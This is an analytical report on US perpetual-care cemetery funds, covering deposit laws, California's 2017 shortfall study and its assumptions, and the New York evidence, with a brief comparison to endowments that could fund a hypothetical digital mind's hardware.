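# Perpetual-care cemetery funds: shortfall, theft and abandonment, and what they predict for funds that keep digital minds running

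## What a perpetual-care fund promises and how it works

A perpetual-care fund is a trust that holds money for the permanent upkeep of a cemetery. When the cemetery sells a grave, it puts part of the price into the trust. A trustee invests the money, and the interest and dividends pay for mowing and repairs. Legislatures in the United States have used several names for these funds, including endowment-care fund and permanent maintenance fund, but they all work in much the same way.

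Perpetual care appeals to buyers because they pay only once. The Idaho Department of Finance's *Endowment Care Cemeteries* describes care that comes "without extra cost to the purchaser after initial payment". Contracts word the promise more narrowly. The *Perpetual Care Cemeteries* chapter of the Texas Health and Safety Code requires every sales contract to carry a fixed statement that the cemetery has a care fund conforming to state law, and that perpetual care covers the upkeep and repair of the grounds and their roads. The statement does not assure buyers that the fund is big enough.

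Perpetual care also covers the cemetery more than the individual grave. According to the Texas Department of Banking's *FAQs*, the fee covers the grounds and mausoleums but not the markers, so a family can't use the care fund to repair a fallen headstone. Many cemeteries run a separate fund for markers, which Texas neither requires nor regulates. New York's regulations, reproduced by Justia, define maintenance more broadly, as fencing, the removal of grass and weeds, and other ordinary care, including monument care that the cemetery pays for from its funds.

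### One sale, from the price to the mowing

If a family in Texas buys a grave for $2,000, at least $300 must go to the care fund, because the state's minimum deposit is 15 percent. The purchase agreement must show the fund's share separately from the total, and the salesperson may not earn a commission on that share.

The operator must deposit the $300 by the 20th day after the end of the month in which the family finishes paying. If the last instalment arrives on 3 March, the deposit is due by 20 April. If a family pays over five years, the law may not require the operator to deposit anything for that grave until five years after the sale.

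The money goes to a bank or trust company in Texas, which may share no more than one director with the operator. The $300 is then principal, money that the trustee invests and the operator normally may not spend. The trustee keeps it apart from the operator's accounts but can invest it with the deposits from every other grave, and with the care funds of other cemeteries, provided it keeps separate records for each.

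If the fund earns 4 percent a year in interest and dividends, the family's $300 brings in $12. The trustee pays this income to the operator, who may spend it only on care. Some states also let a fund pay out part of its growth. The $12 is combined with the income from the other deposits and helps pay for one mowing crew for the whole cemetery. The International Cemetery and Funeral Association (1998), the industry's trade body, recommended that the operator alone decide what to spend the income on first.

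A fund's coverage is its income for the year divided by the year's upkeep cost. If a grave's share of the upkeep is $12, the $12 of income gives full coverage. If the share is $20, coverage is 60 percent and the shortfall is $8. The California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau, which regulates the state's private cemeteries, explained this to legislators using a $100 deposit. It said the cemetery can never spend the $100, and any upkeep that the earnings on it don't cover has to be funded from somewhere else, usually the cemetery's own business.

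### As far as the income permits

Section 1507 of New York's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law (New York State Senate, *Trust funds*, 2024) requires a cemetery corporation to keep a permanent maintenance fund, whose income goes to the grounds as a whole, and a current maintenance fund for everyday expenses. A buyer can pay extra for the perpetual care of a particular lot. The corporation must then agree to care for that lot perpetually, but only "to the extent that the income" from the payment "will permit".

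Mount Lebanon Cemetery's *Perpetual Care (Endowed Care) Price List* (2022) put the extra sum at $3,122 for a single grave. According to guidance from the state's funeral directors, published by Schneps Media, some cemeteries offer individual perpetual care as a voluntary charge, and no cemetery may refuse a burial because the family has not paid for it.

Each endowed lot has something like its own account. By 15 March every year, the corporation's officers divide the previous year's income among the lots and charge each lot for its care. The corporation credits any money left over to that lot, for years when its income doesn't cover its care. Once a lot's credit is gone and its income falls short, the corporation can cut back on the extra care without breaking the agreement. It still has a general duty, under the same section, to maintain and preserve the cemetery and all its lots.

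The International Cemetery and Funeral Association took a similar position for the whole industry. Its guidelines state that an operator may choose to subsidise upkeep but should have no obligation to provide more care than the income pays for. They also call an "adequate" level of maintenance quite subjective and advise against general standards. A trade body has obvious reasons to prefer both positions, which together leave a buyer with little to hold an operator to. On this reading, the principal is permanent, but the standard of care rises and falls with what the principal earns.

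### Who owes the duty and who can enforce it

The buyer acquires a right more than a piece of land. The Texas Health and Safety Code defines a plot owner as the holder of an "exclusive right of sepulture", the right to bury someone in that space. The operator, which statutes often call the cemetery authority or cemetery corporation, sells the right, makes the deposit and does the mowing. In much of the country the operator can be an ordinary company, but New York requires a nonprofit. Town of Eaton's *Abandoned cemeteries and municipal responsibilities* (2023) traces the state's current rules to public outrage over a 1949 attorney general's report on abuses in the trade.

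The operator owes the care mainly to the people who are or will be buried in the cemetery rather than to the buyer, which is unusual for a consumer purchase. Texas and California law describe this duty in almost the same words, and in both states the fund also protects the public from a place of "reproach and desolation". Texas classes care funds as charitable, as does New York in *Trusts for cemetery purposes* (New York State Senate, 2014). This matters because a private trust ordinarily needs identifiable beneficiaries, and the old rule against perpetuities limits how long private arrangements can tie up property. Texas law exempts contributions to care funds from both objections, so a trust for the dead can be valid and last indefinitely.

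The dead cannot sue, however, and the trustee may do less on their behalf than a buyer would expect. California's trustees must act with reasonable care and skill and set aside some income to replace investment losses. The State of Alabama's *Endowment Care Cemetery Trust Agreement* (2023), a sample form for cemeteries that appoint a board instead of a bank, requires at least three bonded trustees who live in the state. It forbids any withdrawal of principal. But the trustees do not have to check whether the operator has deposited what it owes, or whether the figure is right when it requests income. The operator can also dismiss them on thirty days' notice. In New York, a cemetery corporation that has placed its funds with a bank needs a judge's approval to take them back or name another trustee, which makes an inconvenient trustee harder to remove.

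Plot owners have some power over how a fund is spent. In Texas, five of them acting together can sue directors who neglect the grounds. The court may order the directors to spend the fund's distributions on care, or appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of the fund and spends the distributions instead. But if the court finds that the directors were substantially spending the distributions as the law requires, it must award them their costs and legal fees. The suit also cannot win more care than the distributions will pay for. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Rights of Plot Owners in Cemetery Operated by Nonprofit Cemetery Corporation* makes plot owners in nonprofit cemeteries shareholders with a vote for the officers. In New York, the owner of an endowed lot may inspect and copy the records of its care fund during office hours.

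Descendants have weaker rights than many families assume. Only plot owners can bring the Texas suit, so a grandchild who hasn't inherited a plot cannot. An heir of a plot owner can demand a hearing when a small cemetery applies to give up its perpetual-care certificate, but the request must arrive within 14 days of a single newspaper notice, which a family that has moved away is unlikely to see. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Private Care of Graves* also preserves relatives' right to tend a grave themselves in certain cemeteries run by trustees.

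Most of the enforcement therefore falls to the regulator. In Texas this is the banking department, whose powers, listed in the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Establishment and Purposes of Fund*, include examining records, ordering an operator to stop a practice and starting receivership proceedings. In New York it is a Cemetery Board made up of the secretary of state, the attorney general and the health commissioner. If a Texas fund's distributions are too small to maintain the cemetery and nobody else will contribute, the banking commissioner may ask a court to modify or end the fund, and the court may transfer its assets to a willing nonprofit, city or county.

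### From the first sale to the last

For most of a cemetery's working life, the care fund is a supplement. The operator commonly pays for a good part of the upkeep with revenue from selling graves and performing burials. Visitors who see well-kept lawns may credit the care fund, when much of the money comes from that year's customers.

Sales then taper off over years, so a cemetery can be effectively sold out while it still has a few spaces left. Costs also fall, because a cemetery with few burials needs a smaller office and staff. An operator can keep selling for longer by fitting in more graves, for example by removing roads in an old section. Eventually sales revenue stops, and the care fund has to pay for upkeep alone or with outside money. Under New York law, when a cemetery corporation has conveyed its last burial right, whatever remains in its current maintenance fund moves into the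 permanent one. Income from the permanent fund then pays for the cemetery's maintenance, as NYSAC, the association of New York cemeteries, tells prospective buyers.

The California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau compared a care fund to a retirement account. The comparison fits the fund's purpose, but California operators may spend the fund's income from the first year, and the Bureau found that most had historically spent all of it every year, whatever the age of the cemetery. Income spent in the early decades cannot compound for the later ones, when the cemetery has little other income. The Bureau suggested that cemeteries defer spending it, but conceded that some with weak sales could not afford to. It also noted that falling sales leave less money for security, so vandalism becomes more likely as the repair budget shrinks.

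Green-Wood Cemetery in Brooklyn shows how slowly a cemetery can reach that point. It opened in 1838 and holds more than 570,000 dead on 478 acres. Richard Moylan, then its president, told Marketplace for *Who pays to maintain old graves at a cemetery?* (2024) that he had begun to worry about running out of space more than 20 years earlier and was still planning for it. The law professor Tanya Marsh said in the same article that laws requiring deposits go back only some 50 to 100 years, so a cemetery older than that has care money from only some of its graves but has to maintain them all.

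### Money for the funeral is a separate trust

Many people who buy a grave in advance also prepay for the coffin and the service. This money goes into a pre-need trust or an insurance policy, under different rules from a care fund. Texas Department of Banking's *Our Purpose* explains that a seller in Texas must hold a separate permit or sell through a firm that has one. A pre-need trust ends when the customer dies and all its money, including the principal, pays for the goods and services, whereas a care fund is supposed never to spend its principal. The protections also differ, because a state guaranty fund backs a prepaid funeral contract if the seller defaults, according to Texas Department of Banking's *Information About Prepaid Funeral Planning*. The same operator often sells both products, which makes them easy to confuse.

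### Cemeteries outside the rules

The law may not require most American burial grounds to keep a care fund. Marsh estimated that North Carolina has about 30,000 cemeteries, of which the state regulates about 100. Like most states, it exempts cemeteries owned by religious bodies, families or individuals.

Texas exempts church and government cemeteries, nonprofit associations of plot owners, and family, fraternal or community cemeteries of up to ten acres. New York has no jurisdiction over religious, municipal, family and national cemeteries, according to Poughkeepsie Rural Cemetery's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A religious corporation in the state must still keep any perpetual-care money it accepts apart from its other funds. Exempt cemeteries can still have funds. Maine's towns, for example, can hold perpetual-care money for lots in their own cemeteries, according to the Maine Municipal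 Association's *Cemetery Trust Funds*.

The other common reason for exempting a cemetery is its age. California requires a care fund only from private cemeteries founded on or after 7 September 1955. Of the 195 cemeteries that the California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau licensed at the time of its study, 142 were older than that, but 138 of them had set up a fund anyway and had to follow the same rules as the newer cemeteries. Very small cemeteries can sometimes leave the system. In Texas, a cemetery that volunteered for perpetual care may apply to surrender its certificate if it covers no more than ten acres, has few burials and holds less than $30,000 in its fund. It must then take down any sign that calls it a perpetual-care cemetery, but the money stays in an irrevocable trust for the graves.

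### The same promise to a digital mind

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers, such as a possible future AI system with experiences or interests of its own. People disagree about whether any present system qualifies. Such a mind would need electricity, working hardware and somebody to look after both for as long as it ran, and it might outlast the person or company that first paid for them. A founder who wanted it to continue could set up the equivalent of a perpetual-care fund by paying one large sum, which a trustee would invest and an operator would draw income from to keep the machines running. As with a grave, a single payment would have to cover a cost with no end date, and the mind would depend on the trustee and the operator long after the founder who chose them had died.

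## What states require cemeteries to deposit

State legislatures set the minimum for that single payment for a grave. Most states that regulate care funds require the cemetery to deposit a share of the grave's price. A few instead require a fixed sum, usually an amount per square foot, regardless of the price.

In 2017 the California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau asked regulators in other states what deposits they required, and published the answers as of 1 August. Of the 37 states listed, 30 required cemeteries to deposit a share of the price, and 24 of these set the share for an ordinary grave at 10 or 15 percent. Six, including California, set a fixed sum, and Delaware had no deposit law. The table shows a selection of these states. Its last column applies each rule to a $2,000 grave of 26 square feet, the size the Bureau used in its own figures.

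| State | Minimum deposit for a grave, August 2017 | Deposit on a $2,000 grave |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 25% of net price | $500 |
| Texas | 15% of net price, with a floor per square foot | $300 |
| Georgia | 15% of net price, at least $65 (linked to consumer prices) | $300 |
| Florida | 10% of net price, at least $25 | $200 |
| Nevada | $5 per square foot | $130 |
| California | $4.50 per square foot | $117 |
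| Arizona | $2.75 per square foot | $71.50 |
| Utah | $1.50 per square foot | $39 |
| Nebraska | 25 or 50 cents per square foot, by type of cemetery | $6.50 or $13 |
| Delaware | No law | None |

Legislatures may have changed some of these rules since. Texas still requires 15 percent, but California has replaced its fixed sum with a share of the price.

New York, which is not on the Bureau's list, requires at least 10 percent of the gross proceeds of a sale to go to the permanent maintenance fund and another 15 percent to current maintenance, according to the law as published by the New York State Senate. The sale of a $2,000 grave therefore provides at least $200 for the permanent fund and $300 for current maintenance. The cemetery must also add $35 to the permanent fund at each burial. A judge can raise or lower the percentages for a particular cemetery if the cemetery or the state's Cemetery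 Board applies.

A deposit set as a share of the price rises when cemeteries charge more, so legislators don't have to amend the law to keep up with inflation. But discounts can reduce the deposit, because many states count the net price, which is what the buyer pays after any discount. If a Florida cemetery sells a $2,000 grave for $1,200, the deposit drops from $200 to $120, although the grave costs just as much to mow. Louisiana counted the gross price in 2017, so it would still have required $200.

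A percentage of the sale price also has little to do with what upkeep costs. Ten percent of a $600 grave in a small town is only $60. Some states set a minimum deposit for this reason, but the minimums are often very low. Florida's $25 minimum matters only for graves that sell for less than $250.

A deposit set per square foot is arguably closer to the cost of care, since a larger plot takes longer to mow, but the rate stays the same until the legislature changes it. In 2017, Nebraska's lower rate was 25 cents a square foot, the same rate California adopted in 1939.

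### California's minimum since 1939

California's first minimum deposit was $6.50 for a grave and applied to cemeteries that chose to have a care fund. The legislature changed the figure nine times between 1951 and 2008. The next table adjusts each minimum for inflation to 2024 dollars, using annual averages of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers. Most of the years in the table are those in which the legislature acted, but a new minimum sometimes took effect the following January, so some of the adjusted figures could be off by a year's inflation.

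| Year | Minimum deposit per grave | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | $6.50 | $147 |
| 1951 | $13.00 | $157 |
| 1957 | $16.90 | $189 |
| 1961 | $22.10 | $232 |
| 1969 | $26.00 | $222 |
| 1976 | $32.50 | $179 |
| 1980 | $39.00 | $148 |
| 1986 | $45.50 | $130 |
| 1992 | $58.50 | $131 |
| 2008, before the increase | $58.50 | $85 |
| 2009 | $117.00 | $171 |
| 2021 | $117.00 | $135 |
| 2024 | $250.00, or 10% of net price if greater | $250 |

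The minimum rose in real terms until 1961. Over the next 47 years it lost almost two-thirds of its real value, even though the legislature raised it five times. Inflation in the 1970s caused much of the loss. Between 1969 and 1980 the required deposit went up by half, but its purchasing power fell by a third. The legislature also did not change the minimum for 16 years after 1992.

The California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau's *2008 Summary of Legislation* (2008) describes the next change, which doubled the deposits and added a $70 deposit for scattering ashes in a cemetery garden. The doubling restored the minimum for graves to roughly its 1976 value.

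### What the minimum earns

Care funds in California earned an average of 4.66 percent a year in spendable income between 2012 and 2016. At that rate, a $117 deposit brings in $5.45 a year. The Bureau estimated that each space would cost $11.34 a year to maintain in the long run, so the income covers 48 percent of the cost and falls $5.89 short. The $11.34 is an average that includes niches, the small compartments that hold ashes, so a full-sized grave probably costs more to maintain.

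At a yield of 4.66%, the deposit needed to earn the yearly cost of $11.34 was about $243, more than twice what the law required.

Earlier deposits were smaller, though they have had longer to grow. California requires trustees to add at least half of a fund's realised capital gains to its principal. If a $6.50 deposit from 1939 had kept pace with consumer prices, it would have been worth about $112 by 2016 and earned $5.23. The 1961 deposit, the largest in real terms before 2024, would have been worth about $177 and earned $8.27. A grave's upkeep cost $11.34, so a fund that only matched inflation could not have covered it from any minimum deposit made before 2024. A fund that grew faster than prices could have earned more. The Bureau, which did not adjust for inflation, similarly wrote that the minimums "may never have been enough".

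In 2016 about 60 percent of California's care-fund cemeteries reported depositing more than the required minimum. Their deposits for an adult grave averaged $329, and one cemetery reported $3,446. The average counts every cemetery equally, however many graves it sold, so a few cemeteries with very large deposits could raise it considerably. The other 40 percent or so deposited the minimum. The Bureau gave low deposits as one reason for a statewide shortfall of about $53 million a year.

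### California's present rule

In 2021 the legislature passed AB 651, which replaced the fixed sum. Under *Minimum deposit* in the California Health and Safety Code, a cemetery must now deposit 10 percent of the net price of a grave or $250, whichever is greater, up to $10,000. The $250 minimum therefore applies to graves that sell for less than $2,500, and the cap to those above $100,000. The same rule applies to crypts, the spaces for coffins in a mausoleum. The minimum is $150 for niches and for scattered ashes.

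Counsel Stack's *California § 8738*, a legal database entry, lists the section as taking effect on 1 January 2022 and becoming operative on 1 January 2024. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB651* (2021), a bill-tracking site's summary, describes an increase spread over three years, so a smaller rise may have applied between those dates.

At the study's 4.66 percent yield, $250 earns $11.65 a year, just enough to cover the estimated upkeep cost of $11.34. That estimate dates from 2016, however. If upkeep costs have risen with consumer prices, the same care cost about $14.80 in 2024, and the income from $250 covers only 79 percent of it. Covering it in full would take a deposit of about $318, which the 10 percent rule requires only when a grave sells for $3,180 or more. The fund also has to earn the average yield, and the Bureau identified 42 cemeteries whose funds had yielded only 3.23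 percent. At that rate, $250 earns about $8 a year.

The $250 minimum is not linked to inflation, although the Bureau recommended linking it. A draft amendment in the California Assembly Business and Professions Committee's *Agenda* (2021) would have adjusted the minimum every year with the Consumer Price Index, but the enacted section leaves this out. Prices need to rise only about 8 percent above their 2024 level for the $250 to be worth less than the minimum was in 1961. Inflation should do less damage this time, because the 10 percent share rises with grave prices and fewer graves will sell for under $2,500 over time. Deposits on the cheapest graves will still lose value.

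### Cemeteries that the deposit rules miss

Raising the minimum deposit brings in no money for graves sold before a cemetery began making deposits, and such graves are a large part of the problem at older cemeteries. Most of the cemeteries the Bureau licensed predate California's 1955 requirement, and 68 of them opened before 1900. A cemetery that opened in 1890 and made its first deposit in 1940 would have fifty years of graves for which it had deposited nothing.

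Cemeteries that predated the requirement were only somewhat overrepresented among the 42 that the Bureau thought might have the most difficulty. They made up 34 of the 42, or 81 percent, compared with 73 percent of all the cemeteries the Bureau licensed. The 42 also tended to be small, and all but six covered less than 100 acres.

Under the California Legislature's *AB 3254*, any cemetery that collects a care deposit, even an otherwise exempt one, becomes subject to the state's entire cemetery act. An operator that never offers perpetual care may not have to comply with it.

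Florida's 10 percent rule does not apply to community cemeteries. The state classed Evergreen Cemetery in Leesburg as one, so it had no legal duty to keep a fund for the years after it stopped making money. Visitors found tall grass over the headstones, along with trash, tires and old office furniture. The cemetery's listed president told reporters that the business had closed because it was not profitable, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Families raise concerns over neglected Evergreen Cemetery in Lake County*. Shaun Wethington, who cleans her family's graves there at least once a month, said she had contacted the management repeatedly until nobody answered.

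A care fund might not have kept Evergreen in good order. When a Florida cemetery that is required to make deposits sells a grave for $500, it must set aside $50, which earns about $2.33 a year at the California yield. That might pay for occasional mowing. But a fund would still have left the families with a pool of money and a trustee to ask about it.

### Support for higher minimums and resistance to them

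Most California cemeteries add the required deposit to the price of the grave as a fee, so the buyer normally pays for any increase. Operators therefore have reasons both to oppose and to support a higher minimum. It makes their graves more expensive, and an exempt cemetery nearby does not have to charge it. But all competitors under the same rules do, and the operator receives the income from the deposits.

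The 2008 increase passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 28, after a 7 to 2 vote in committee, according to Plural's legislative tracking page, *SB 1135* (2008). The tally doesn't include opponents' reasons. The cost to buyers is an obvious possible reason, but some members may have objected to other parts of the bill.

AB 651 had no opposition on file when the Assembly committee heard it in April 2021. The City of Compton sponsored the bill. Woodlawn Memorial Park, a cemetery in the city, had fallen into neglect, and the state attorney general said its care fund could not cover its upkeep. The Los Angeles Sentinel quoted Jerry Desmond of the Cemetery and Mortuary Association, the industry's state trade body, as "pleased" that the bill raised the minimum contributions.

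Some years earlier, a focus group that included representatives of 55 cemeteries and the association's executive director had helped the Bureau design its 2017 study. The group's members agreed that the minimums had to rise and generally supported basing them on the net price. The Bureau used their sales data to estimate that the new rule could bring in an average of $562 for each grave, $914 for each crypt and $354 for each niche, with a median of $536 across all spaces. It had calculated that each future sale would need to add $526, because new buyers would have to make up for the shortfall in past deposits as well as pay for the care of their own graves.

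This agreement is limited evidence that the new minimum is high enough. The average cemetery was already depositing more than $250 for a grave, so many cemeteries had to change little to meet the minimum. The Bureau also acknowledged that no single figure would suit every cemetery. Its 42 weakest would have needed about $2,876 from each future sale, while 21 others needed almost nothing more. A minimum high enough for the 42 weakest would overcharge buyers nearly everywhere else.

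California's figure is also slow to change because it is set by statute. AB 651 originally required the Bureau to adopt its own recommendations by regulation. The Assembly Business and Professions Committee's analysis warned that this might not give the Bureau authority to change amounts written into the Health and Safety Code, and recommended amending the code directly. The legislature did so, so raising the $250 floor will take another bill.

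In a later hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Senator Laura Richardson, whose district includes a repeatedly vandalised cemetery, argued that people who paid into endowments had paid for perpetual care. She said a report due in 2027 would arrive in March instead, so that lawmakers could move forward with legislation.

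## Measuring whether the funds cover the cost of care

Judging whether deposits are big enough requires an estimate of how much money the cemetery will eventually need. That amount is the yearly cost of upkeep divided by the spendable yield, the share of its value that a fund can pay out each year without reducing the principal. Each dollar of yearly upkeep requires $20 of capital at a yield of 5 percent, $25 at 4 percent and about $33 at 3 percent.

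David Zinner's *Responses to "Fully Funded Cemetery Maintenance Funds"* includes an example that Doug Kinzer, a cemetery manager and consultant in Florida, sent him in about 2001. Contractors there charged around $45 to mow, trim and edge an acre once, so 39 cuts a year on 50 acres cost $87,750. A fund earning 4 percent would need about $2.19 million to pay for that, before any spending on roads, mausoleums or records. California's care funds earned 4.66 or 3.44 percent, depending on how the yield is measured. At those rates the fund would need $1.88 million or $2.55 million.

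Zinner, who ran the Jewish funeral organisation Kavod v'Nichum, complained that states did not do this calculation. He wrote that the deposit percentages were arbitrary and that states had no power to compel adequate funding. John Llewellyn of Forest Lawn, a cemetery company in the Los Angeles area, agreed that states set minimums without checking whether they were enough. He thought that many cemeteries, if not most, were not on track to cover their upkeep. Forest Lawn projected its own fund and costs every year, and its board wanted the fund to cover all upkeep by the time the cemetery was 80 percent sold. That would leave the remaining sales to make up a shortfall if the forecast was wrong.

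Llewellyn still opposed closer regulation, because upkeep varies so much between cemeteries. Forest Lawn waters its grass all year and looks after a large collection of statues, while cemeteries elsewhere rely on rain. Hayden Burrus, an actuary, wanted closer monitoring. He had found that saving 25 to 30 percent of the price was adequate for one client, which is about twice what most states require. But he said the right share depends on how early a cemetery starts saving. Both men's points are reasons to test each cemetery separately.

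### California's 2017 study

In 2015 the California legislature ordered the California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau to find out whether each licensed cemetery's care fund could pay for the cemetery's future upkeep. All 191 cemeteries with care funds answered a questionnaire about their land and the number of spaces they had sold. The Bureau used the cemeteries' annual reports for 2012 to 2016 to find each fund's value and income and each cemetery's maintenance costs. It left out five small family cemeteries with no public sales and six that had not filed the reports it needed.

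The other 180 cemeteries had made deposits for 8.29 million spaces, and their funds held $1.20 billion, or about $145 a space. The Bureau estimated that these spaces would cost $94.0 million a year to maintain in the long run. The funds earned $41.3 million in 2016, which was 44 percent of that cost and left a shortfall of $52.7 million.

The Bureau then divided the shortfall by the funds' average yield of 4.66 percent and found that they needed another $1.13 billion for spaces already sold, which would almost double the funds' size. The cemeteries also expected to sell about 4 million more spaces. At $11.34 each, these would add $45.3 million to the yearly cost and require $973 million of capital. The Bureau divided the total of $2.10 billion by the number of expected sales to get its figure of $526 for each future sale.

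The study's table for future spaces gives their yearly cost as $41.6 million, but the worksheet in the appendix has $45.3 million. Only the worksheet figure fits the other figures, because 4 million spaces at $11.34 come to $45.3 million, and dividing that by 4.66 percent gives the published $973 million. The lower figure would have given $893 million and may be left over from an earlier draft. Correcting it changes none of the totals.

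Behind the statewide average, the Bureau found large differences between cemeteries:

- 21 cemeteries already had enough income to maintain the spaces they had sold, and their funds needed very little growth.
- 117 cemeteries fell short, and their funds had to grow by about $431 for each future sale.
- 42 cemeteries might find it harder to catch up, and their funds had to grow by about $2,876 for each future sale, though the Bureau noted that their situations could change.

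Yields explain only a small part of the difference between $431 and $2,876. The 117 cemeteries earned 5.44 percent on average and the 42 earned 3.23 percent. Earning $11.34 a year takes about $208 of capital at the first rate and $351 at the second, a difference of $143. The rest must come from higher upkeep costs, bigger past shortfalls or fewer spaces left to sell. If a cemetery has sold 10,000 graves, is short by the state average of $136 on each and has 500 graves left, it needs an extra $2,720 from every remaining buyer. Few buyers would pay that when a nearby cemetery doesn't charge it, so a higher minimum deposit can't close the shortfall at a cemetery that is nearly full.

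The statewide figure also understates the local shortfalls. The Bureau subtracted total income from total cost, so any surplus at the 21 best-funded cemeteries reduces the statewide shortfall, even though in practice one cemetery's surplus doesn't pay for another's care.

### Two yields in one calculation

The $1.13 billion estimate uses two different yields. The Bureau measured the shortfall from what the funds earned in 2016, which was 3.44 percent of their year-end value. It then assumed that new money would earn 4.66 percent, the average for 2012 to 2016. But a trustee would normally invest new deposits together with the existing fund, so there is no reason to expect the new money to earn more than the old.

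Using one yield throughout gives a different answer:

| | At 4.66% | At 3.44% | As published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital needed for spaces already sold | $2.02 billion | $2.73 billion | $2.33 billion |
| Capital held at the end of 2016 | $1.20 billion | $1.20 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Gap | $0.82 billion | $1.53 billion | $1.13 billion |
| Coverage | 60% | 44% | 44% |
| Needed from each future sale, including its own upkeep | $448 | $713 | $526 |

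The gap could therefore be 28 percent smaller than the published figure or 35 percent larger. The published figure is a reasonable middle estimate, though apparently by accident, because a single yield of about 4.03 percent would produce it. That yield is also close to the payout limit in a rule published by the New York State Senate, which treats a yearly payout of up to 4 percent of a fund's market value as prudent if the cemetery has adopted a written investment policy.

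It isn't clear which of the two yields is the better guide. Income may have been poor in 2016. The 4.66 percent may also be an average across cemeteries that counted small and large funds equally. The Bureau averaged deposits that way but did not explain how it averaged yields. If it used the same method, small funds with high yields could have pulled the average above the yield on the money as a whole, and 3.44 percent would be the better rate for a statewide total.

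The choice affects whether the state's new minimum deposit appears sufficient. The Bureau estimated that each sale needed $526, which the expected median deposit of $536 just covered. If the funds keep earning 3.44 percent, each sale needs $713 and the median deposit is $177 short.

Yields can also drop for years at a time. In 2010 New York's Division of Cemeteries reported that nonprofit cemeteries had lost as much as 30 percent of their interest revenue, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Nonprofit Cemeteries in New York Hearing Death Rattles*. One of them, in Chester, had less than $100,000 and could spend only the interest. "Before 2008, we were at least treading water," a member of its board said. If a cemetery's yield falls 30 percent, it needs 43 percent more capital to pay for the same care.

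All of these estimates assume that the principal keeps up with inflation after the fund pays out its income. With inflation at 2 percent, a fund that pays out 4.66 percent has to earn 6.66 percent after expenses.

### What upkeep costs after the last sale

The cost estimate is at least as uncertain as the yield. The Bureau assumed that, in the long run, maintaining a space would cost 80 percent of what it did in 2016. Its figures imply a 2016 cost of about $117.5 million, or $14.17 a space. The Bureau expected the cost to fall because a cemetery that no longer makes a profit will have fewer staff and may lower its maintenance from its own standard to the minimum that state law requires.

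The first reason is a real saving, but the second is a cut in service, which a buyer who chose the cemetery for its lawns might not regard as perpetual care. A fund may therefore pass the test with only enough money to maintain a shabbier cemetery than the one the buyer saw.

The Bureau offered no evidence from sold-out cemeteries for its 80 percent figure. It also applied the same reduction to every cemetery. A cemetery that was nearly full in 2016 had probably already let staff go, so taking off another 20 percent would count the saving twice. Costs could also rise, because old trees come down, roads break up and mausoleum roofs leak.

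The next table shows how much the gap for spaces already sold depends on this assumption. Each figure uses the same yield for old and new money.

| Long-run cost as a share of 2016 | Gap at 4.66% | Gap at 3.44% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.32 billion | $2.21 billion |
| 80% (the Bureau's assumption) | $0.82 billion | $1.53 billion |
| 60% | $0.31 billion | $0.85 billion |

The gap disappears only if costs fall to 48 percent of their 2016 level at the higher yield, or 35 percent at the lower one. Whether that is plausible depends on what counts as care. Kinzer's price for mowing in Florida works out to $1,755 an acre each year, or roughly $2,400 in 2016 prices. At the 1,500 spaces an acre that cemeteries commonly assume when planning, the Bureau's California estimate of $11.34 a space comes to about $17,000 an acre, around seven times as much.

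This comparison between Florida and California is crude. Much of the difference in cost must be water, which is expensive in a dry state, along with repairs, security, insurance and an office. The number of spaces per acre also varies a lot, because niches take up far less ground than graves. Still, the comparison suggests that many California funds could already pay for basic mowing. They earned an average of $4.98 a space in 2016, and mowing at Kinzer's price would cost about $1.60. A cemetery whose fund covers 44 percent of the cost of care is probably brown, cracked and understaffed, but it may still be mowed.

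The average doesn't help a cemetery whose fund is far below it. A small cemetery also can't easily hire a caretaker for only 44 percent of the hours, and some of its costs, such as insurance, are not much lower than a large cemetery's.

### What the California total leaves out

The estimate covers only spaces for which a cemetery made a deposit, although an older cemetery's fund will also have to maintain the graves sold before deposits began. The Bureau asked how many acres of sold land contained spaces with deposits, which would have let it divide the upkeep between the two kinds of grave, but it did not describe its method. If it left out the cost of the older graves, the real shortfall at sold-out cemeteries will be larger than the study's estimate.

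The six cemeteries with missing reports may also matter, since cemeteries that fail to file accounts are unlikely to be the best run. But six out of 186 can't change the statewide picture much unless they are very large.

The Bureau described its study as a general model, not a detailed actuarial analysis. A detailed analysis would have needed each cemetery's prices, inventory and future capital projects, and would have tested them under several economic scenarios. A model that uses a typical year's maintenance will miss large, occasional expenses such as a new mausoleum roof, which can cost many times a year's mowing.

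The total of $2.10 billion also depends on future sales that may not happen. The Bureau relied on the cemeteries' own plans for about 4 million more spaces, and assumed 1,500 spaces an acre where a cemetery did not know its figure. If the cemeteries sold only half as many spaces, each sale would have to bring in about $809 instead of $526, because half as many buyers would have to cover the past shortfall of $1.13 billion. The $809 excludes the cost of looking after the unsold land. A cemetery that fits in more spaces than it planned could collect less from each sale.

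Cremation makes sales harder to forecast. Law professor Tanya Marsh told Marketplace that sufficient funding is a "constant concern" for cemeteries, especially as more families choose cremation. The National Funeral Directors Association expects the national cremation rate to pass 82 percent by 2045. Some of those families will buy a niche, which brings in a smaller deposit than a grave under California's rules, and others will buy nothing from a cemetery.

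Most of these omissions suggest a larger shortfall. But some cemeteries deposit well above the minimum, and the study's cost figure may include a standard of care that nobody will maintain. If long-run costs fall by about a fifth, a fair estimate of the gap for spaces already sold is $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion. The finding that 159 of the 180 cemeteries were short depends less on the yield than the dollar total does, but the Bureau did not publish figures for individual cemeteries, so it is unclear how many were close to having enough.

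### New York and other states

The evidence from New York is much thinner. David Fleming reported in slides that 74 percent of the state's large cemeteries and 66 percent of its small ones are underfunded. Fleming has represented cemeteries and towns for decades and helped the state's Tug Hill Commission prepare its paper on abandoned cemeteries. He gave no source for either figure and did not define "large", "small" or "underfunded". Without a definition, a cemetery might count as underfunded because its income falls short today or because it would fall short after the last plot is sold.

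The slides are copyrighted 2023 but begin with a quotation from 2016, so the figures may be several years older than the copyright date. The 2018 edition of the Tug Hill Commission's paper omits both figures from its main text.

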